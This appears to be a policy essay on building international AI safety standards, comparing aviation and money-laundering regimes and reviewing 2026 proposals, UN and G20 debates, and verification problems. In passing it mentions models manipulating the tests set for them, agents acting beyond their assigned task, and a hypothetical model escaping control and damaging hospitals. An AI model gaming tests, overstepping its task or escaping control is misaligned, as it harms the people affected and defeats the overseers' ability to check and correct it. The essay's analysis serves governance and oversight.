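| | Aviation | Money laundering | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
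| Legal basis | A treaty, with a right to depart from a standard after giving notice | Non-binding recommendations | Mostly non-binding promises |
| Who checks | ICAO's auditors | Officials from other countries | AI institutes test some models; nobody assesses countries |
| Penalty | Lost flights | Slower and dearer dealings with foreign banks | None agreed |
| Who applies it | Other governments | Banks and investors, sometimes governments | Possibly the governments that control chips or large markets |

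A few governments could enforce an AI safety standard by withholding advanced chips from countries that ignored it, much as countries can close their airspace to foreign airlines that don't meet aviation safety standards. They could do this because American companies design most of the leading AI chips, a Taiwanese company makes most of them, and a Dutch company supplies machines that the manufacturer cannot replace. Another possible penalty is loss of access to the strongest American models. Foreign users lost access to two of these in June 2026, when the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw them.

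But these penalties work badly against the United States and China, the countries that matter most. The United States has a reason to meet ICAO's standards because it needs other countries to let its airliners land, but it does not depend on other countries in the same way for frontier models. China does need foreign chips, but the United States already restricts them to slow China down, and Beijing would reasonably suspect that a safety standard enforced by restricting chips was another attempt to slow it down.

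Large markets can apply a second kind of pressure. The EU can restrict sales of a model that breaks the AI Act, which gives it some influence over American companies that want European customers. That influence does not extend to models that a developer uses only inside its own laboratory. Border controls also work poorly for open models, which spread by download.

Aviation standards could also draw on a great deal of engineering knowledge. An auditor can check a country's licensing rules against a detailed list, but there is no agreed test for whether a frontier model is safe.

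### Certifying countries instead of companies

In August 2023, Robert Trager and a large group of co-authors made the fullest attempt to adapt these models to AI. They proposed an International AI Organization that would certify countries whose AI rules met a shared minimum, but would not license companies or approve individual AI models.

The proposal would use trade restrictions to enforce the standards. Members would ban imports of goods from uncertified countries if AI formed part of the supply chain, and could also stop exporting specialised chips to those countries. To be certified, a country might itself have to apply both bans. Each new member would then make it more expensive for other countries to stay out, much as falling below ICAO's minimum standards becomes more expensive for an airline as more countries recognise them.

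Certifying countries has practical advantages. National regulators would do the detailed work in their own languages and under their own laws, and the international body would need to examine only the regulators. Governments might also be more willing to let foreign auditors read their inspection records than examine a company's model. Trager and his co-authors limited the scheme to civilian AI, just as the Chicago Convention covers only civil aircraft.

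The import ban is the weakest part of the scheme. Almost any product may soon involve AI in its design, manufacture or marketing, so customs officers would struggle to decide what to stop. A government that imposed the ban would also have to defend it under WTO rules. If the United States remained uncertified, few countries would refuse American goods to punish it. The scheme could work against a small country that offered itself as a haven for reckless developers, but using it against either of the two leading AI powers would require the support of the other and probably of the EU as well.

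### Proposals made in 2026

In *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, published on 21 September 2026, OpenAI calls for a mechanism to make national and international standards for frontier models complement each other, and for common ways to measure AI systems and report incidents. It wants the United States to lead. Curi (2026), in *OpenAI proposes AI standards after U.S., China talks*, adds that AI institutes around the world would help set the standards through CAISI, the American institute. The rules on incidents would cover failures in testing and in real use.

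Common incident categories would help the United States and China, which plan to set up a warning channel but have not publicly defined what counts as an incident. The categories would also be fairly easy to make binding, since each country could write them into its own reporting law. CAISI is a more doubtful choice as the centre of the system. Other governments would have to rely on an agency whose tasks a US president can change at any time, and China would be unlikely to accept it in that role.

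Tom Wheeler, a former head of the US communications regulator who criticised the White House Accord, argues for enforceable standards agreed by the G7. The FATF is an encouraging precedent because the G7 founded it and its recommendations spread far beyond the group. Each G7 country could also enforce a common text at home. The obstacle is getting the seven to agree, since the US government opposes the kind of rules Wheeler wants.

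In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (2026), Shlomit Wagman, a former chair of the FATF's risk group, assumes that this distrust will last. She argues that Washington and Beijing do not need to agree on privacy, censorship or military use, because neither gains from losing control of an AI system or from a catastrophic biological or cyber attack. She proposes that they settle in advance which warning signs would make both of them slow down or pause particular kinds of work, rather than try to agree on how fast AI may develop.

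Her possible warning signs include:

- AI systems doing a rapidly growing share of AI research on their own;
- models becoming better at manipulating the tests that people set them;
- sharp progress towards dangerous biological or cyber abilities;
- unusual jumps in the use of computing power;
- development methods that make it much harder for people to see what AI systems are doing.

The pause would come before a model reached the dangerous ability. Wagman accepts that perfect verification is impossible and aims to make detection likely enough, and the consequences of cheating serious enough, that both countries prefer to comply.

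This proposal is more precise than anything governments have signed, because it ties an action to a measurement. It would still need specific numbers, and two laboratories could measure AI's share of their research quite differently. Each government would be tempted to accept the method that suited it. It is also unclear what penalty would deter a country that thought it was about to win the race, though losing access to foreign banks would not be enough.

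*We can’t wait for an AI crisis before taking action* (Chesterman and Hall, 2026) proposes a permanent International Artificial Intelligence Agency. Chesterman and Hall were both involved in the UN's advisory body on AI. The agency would support common standards for testing models and reporting incidents, and would help governments to regulate, but it would not license every model. A coalition of willing countries would start it, building on the existing network of AI institutes, and the United States and China would join later.

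Such an agency could begin sooner than a universal treaty, and it would let countries without an institute take part in the network, which they cannot do now. But an agency that only supported common standards would have no more power to enforce them than ISO has.

### The Security Council meeting of September 2026

Company leaders and governments debated these questions on 23 September 2026, at a UN Security Council meeting France had called. According to ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026), Dario Amodei of Anthropic asked countries to agree not to let AI build biological weapons, work out how to verify what models can do, and set common standards for testing and for the risks of misuse and loss of control. Sam Altman of OpenAI said that "the most important decisions cannot be made by labs in San Francisco alone", as quoted in BNN Bloomberg's *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems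 grow more powerful* (2026). He wanted accountable governments to shape those decisions and cooperate internationally. Clément Delangue of Hugging Face, which hosts open models, also spoke.

| Speaker | Position |
|---|---|
| Ed Miliband, British foreign secretary | The companies are right that they cannot prevent disaster alone; Britain will seek a single set of global standards through the G20 |
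| Michael Kratsios, US science adviser | Worries about control are no reason to pause AI or "constrain it with new global governance structure" |
| Fu Cong, Chinese ambassador | Countries should be free to choose their AI technology; warned against cliques and "digital hegemony", and promoted open-source models |
| Jean-Noël Barrot, French foreign minister | Governments must regulate AI, as they did atomic energy, to gain its benefits and avoid the worst |

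Kratsios rejected new global structures, but that leaves some room for agreements between existing agencies or a short list of forbidden uses. Fu's position also leaves some room for common rules. He objected to groups that exclude China and make other countries take sides, and China has since ratified the agreement for its own AI organisation. But his support for open-source models conflicts with any standard that requires developers to be able to shut down their models.

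Unlike a summit, the UN Security Council can make decisions that all UN members must carry out. In 2004 it adopted Resolution 1540, which requires every country to have laws that keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from terrorists and other non-state groups. A similar resolution could require countries to make AI developers prevent their models from helping people build such weapons. Amodei's first request would fit that precedent well. But the United States and China can each veto a resolution, so the council could not impose a standard on either of them.

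### Britain's plan for the G20

Britain takes over the G20 presidency in 2027. The day before the council met, Prime Minister Andy Burnham told the UN General Assembly that he would put AI at the centre of it. B.T.'s *Storbritannien vil lede an i udviklingen af AI-standarder* (2026) quotes him as wanting agreement on common global principles and standards, which would give governments transparency and access. In the same speech he described plans for an AI defence partnership with the United States. Stan's *'Rise to this moment'* (2026) points out that the US president rejects global AI rules.

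The plan became more detailed on 30 November, when Burnham appeared before a committee of senior MPs. The government wants G20 members to agree a "Manchester Compact" based on four guardrails, set out in the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026):

1. People can control AI systems, tell when they are going wrong and step in.
2. Developers are open about the risks they know of and report incidents quickly.
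3. Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
4. AI serves the public good, and bad actors cannot get hold of it.

A standards committee could turn the second and third guardrails into rules by defining an incident, setting a deadline for reporting one and listing the records an outside expert may see. Burnham told the MPs that these experts might work inside the laboratories, according to the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026). The first guardrail describes a result that engineers do not yet know how to guarantee. The fourth is closer to a political aim, and may also be the hardest to persuade China to accept. Burnham spoke of keeping models in the hands of "good actors", which is hard to reconcile with releasing them for anyone to download.

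The British government has promised that the AI Security Institute will publish details of new international standards for discussion before the G20 summit in Miami in December 2026, a commitment that outsiders can check. The institute has resources for the work, as the latest Budget included another £500 million for testing frontier models, strengthening cyber defences, and protecting schools, hospitals and councils. But Chris Elmore, a Foreign Office minister, told Parliament on 27 November that Britain would give full details of its G20 priorities only after the summit.

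Nothing published so far suggests that the compact would be a treaty. G20 leaders normally issue non-binding texts by consensus, and in September their governments endorsed the light-touch Carolina Principles. Krasodomski (2026), in *How the UK should push for safer AI*, argues that Britain can use the presidency to lead on global guardrails but needs the support of the United States and China. Burnham seems to know this, as he called his principles the start of a conversation about "guardrails, to use President Trump's phrase".

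Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Britain is also putting an international agreement ahead of its own AI law, despite pressure from Parliament. A government that waits can avoid burdening its companies with rules that other countries later reject. But ICAO and the FATF both depend on national law, and a compact would too. Britain is asking other governments to accept duties that it has not yet placed on developers at home. If it had already made incident reports compulsory, it could show those governments a working system.

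### Is the science ready?

The best argument against fixing standards now comes from Britain's own AI Security Institute. It wrote to Burnham that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). If governments made a weak test compulsory, companies could pass it and claim that their models were safe.

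The institute also believes, though with great uncertainty, that "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". Waiting for mature tests is therefore dangerous too. Governments could begin with duties that don't depend on them, such as reporting incidents, protecting models from theft and giving qualified testers access before release.

An AI treaty could borrow from ICAO, which adopts recommended practices as well as standards and gives states more freedom to depart from the recommended practices. The treaty could put the lasting duties in its main text and the test methods in annexes that experts revise every year. A test method could start as a recommendation and become a standard once several institutes had obtained the same results with it.

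### Would rivals comply, and could anyone tell?

A country that restrains its AI development puts itself at a disadvantage if its rival continues in secret. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski et al., 2026), a paper from the London think tank Chatham House, describes enforceable agreements as currently politically untenable for both the United States and China. The United States has no incentive to restrain its AI industry through an agreement when it could regulate at home if it wanted to. China cannot accept inspectors who need access to confidential model weights and training methods.

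Leicht is equally pessimistic in *The Early Death of International AI Governance*. He argues that the United States would not join a process led by China and would distrust any country that did. Middle powers would then hesitate to join, because they could lose access to American computing power and models. He also argues that making any agreement verifiable would be politically unacceptable for both great powers.

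Wagman's reply that both countries would suffer from a loss of control is sound, and the two governments' agreement to set up an incident channel suggests that they partly accept it. But a shared interest in avoiding disaster does not determine how much risk each will accept, and a government that believes it is ahead may accept a great deal.

Chesterman and Hall argue that other countries should not wait for the United States and China. This approach suits work on measurement, because a test that Britain, Japan and Singapore develop is useful even if those two ignore it. It would work much less well for a pause in training, because most of the developers who would have to pause are in the United States and China.

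The verification an agreement needs depends on what it requires. Outsiders can estimate chip purchases and electricity use, so they might notice a sudden increase in computing power. They are much less likely to notice that a laboratory has found a better training method, or that AI now does most of its research. Even friendly evaluators face limits. Liam Byrne, one of the MPs questioning Burnham, pointed out that Anthropic had recently redacted much of the evidence in an outside evaluation of how it uses AI.

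Amodei has proposed placing independent evaluators inside companies. Wagman notes that this helps a government to know what its own laboratories are doing, but not what a rival's are. The two countries could try something closer to an ICAO audit, in which each government inspects its own developers and foreign auditors examine how it does so. China might accept that more readily than foreign access to model weights. A government could still hide a project from its own inspectors, so such an audit would be enough to support a duty to report incidents but probably not a promise to stop training.

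### Who would write the rules?

The companies that asked for standards at the Security Council are among the few that could easily afford to meet them. Months of mandatory outside testing would cost OpenAI little relative to its income, but might stop a small competitor from releasing a model at all. *Is AI really getting out of control?* (Krasodomski, 2026) argues that Anthropic's warnings deserve to be taken seriously, but not as a pretext for entrenching American laboratories or escalating the rivalry with Beijing. Wagman had similar doubts when developers called for a slower race, but found the concern harder to dismiss after a researcher resigned from Anthropic over it and agents acted beyond their assigned task.

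Even sincere companies can draft rules that suit themselves. Chesterman and Hall, who want companies to take part but not to set the terms, observe that Altman called in July for a US-led forum on advanced AI without mentioning the UN. Governments cannot leave the companies out, because the companies hold most of the evidence about what their models can do. The FATF has a workable division of roles, in which banks comment on its recommendations and supply expertise but governments make the decisions. To do the same for AI, governments would need enough experts of their own to recognise when a company's technical objection was really a commercial one.

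A simple size threshold, like the one in California's law, would solve part of the problem by protecting small companies, but it would miss a small developer that found a cheap way to build a dangerous model.

Poorer countries have a different complaint. Most cannot regulate frontier models effectively, and Chesterman and Hall expect many to import rules and tools from elsewhere without any say in them. Something similar has happened with the FATF, which has about 40 members, while about 200 countries and territories follow its recommendations. Most countries on its grey list are not rich. An AI certification scheme could easily have the same effect, cutting off a country that had no frontier developer and could not afford a regulator.

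In *We co-led the UN’s dialogue on safe and secure AI* (2026), Paula Bogantes Zamora, Costa Rica's technology minister, and Rebecca Finlay, head of the non-profit Partnership on AI, propose a trust fund to pay for poorer countries to take part. They also want independent testers to check new systems against agreed thresholds before release, and a common safety baseline drawn from texts such as the G7 code and the Seoul commitments. Money for travel would help more countries attend but would not give them votes. ICAO gives each member a vote in its assembly and helps countries correct weaknesses that its auditors find. An AI body that did both, and allowed several years before imposing any penalty, would have a better claim to apply its standards to all countries.

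### Would it take a crisis?

Wilkinson and colleagues conclude that these obstacles may prevent rapid progress until a disaster makes inaction too damaging. Their examples include a collapse in financial markets, the misuse of autonomous weapons or a loss of control over an AI system. They want governments to prepare for such a crisis. Their recommendations include drafting treaties in advance, with agreed limits on unacceptable risks, and giving AI institutes formal powers to respond in an emergency.

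The response to Chernobyl supports the argument. The reactor exploded in April 1986, and by September governments had adopted a treaty requiring countries to give early warning of nuclear accidents. It came into force in October. Negotiators moved quickly partly because experts at the International Atomic Energy Agency had already written non-binding guidelines on the subject. The Option Space, a newsletter on AI policy, reviews a range of disasters and similarly finds that cooperation depends on five conditions being in place before a crisis. Without them, even a severe incident may lead to a poor response.

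COVID-19, which Wilkinson and colleagues treat as a cautionary tale, is a reason not to expect too much from treaty negotiations. It killed millions of people, but governments did not adopt a pandemic treaty until May 2025, and they left the most disputed part, on sharing samples of dangerous viruses and the benefits from them, to a later annex. Chatham House recommends a similar approach for AI, in which governments could draft a treaty now and settle enforcement and limits on sovereignty when they approve it and bring it into force. That would make drafting easier but postpone the questions that divide the United States and China.

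Governments can also agree on binding rules without a disaster to prompt them. They signed the Chicago Convention because they expected air travel to grow after the war, and the G7 set up the FATF in response to years of drug trafficking. The attacks of September 2001 later led the FATF to add recommendations on terrorist financing, but by then it already had members, assessors and a routine for checking countries.

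In July 2026, Yvette Cooper, then Britain's foreign secretary, argued for building AI guardrails now. She compared AI with nuclear technology, where agreement came only after the world had seen what the bomb could do (The Star, *AI poses biggest security challenge of decade, UK’s Cooper warns*, 2026). Chesterman and Hall make the same case, adding that building guardrails before a disaster is almost always cheaper than repairing the damage afterwards.

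A crisis could also make agreement harder. If an American model escaped and damaged Chinese hospitals, the Chinese government might not believe it was an accident, and the US government might classify the evidence. The 1986 treaty on early notification of nuclear accidents followed Chernobyl, where instruments in Sweden detected the radiation before the Soviet government admitted anything. An AI incident may leave no such trace outside the company involved, so governments would need to agree on definitions, contacts and reporting duties beforehand.
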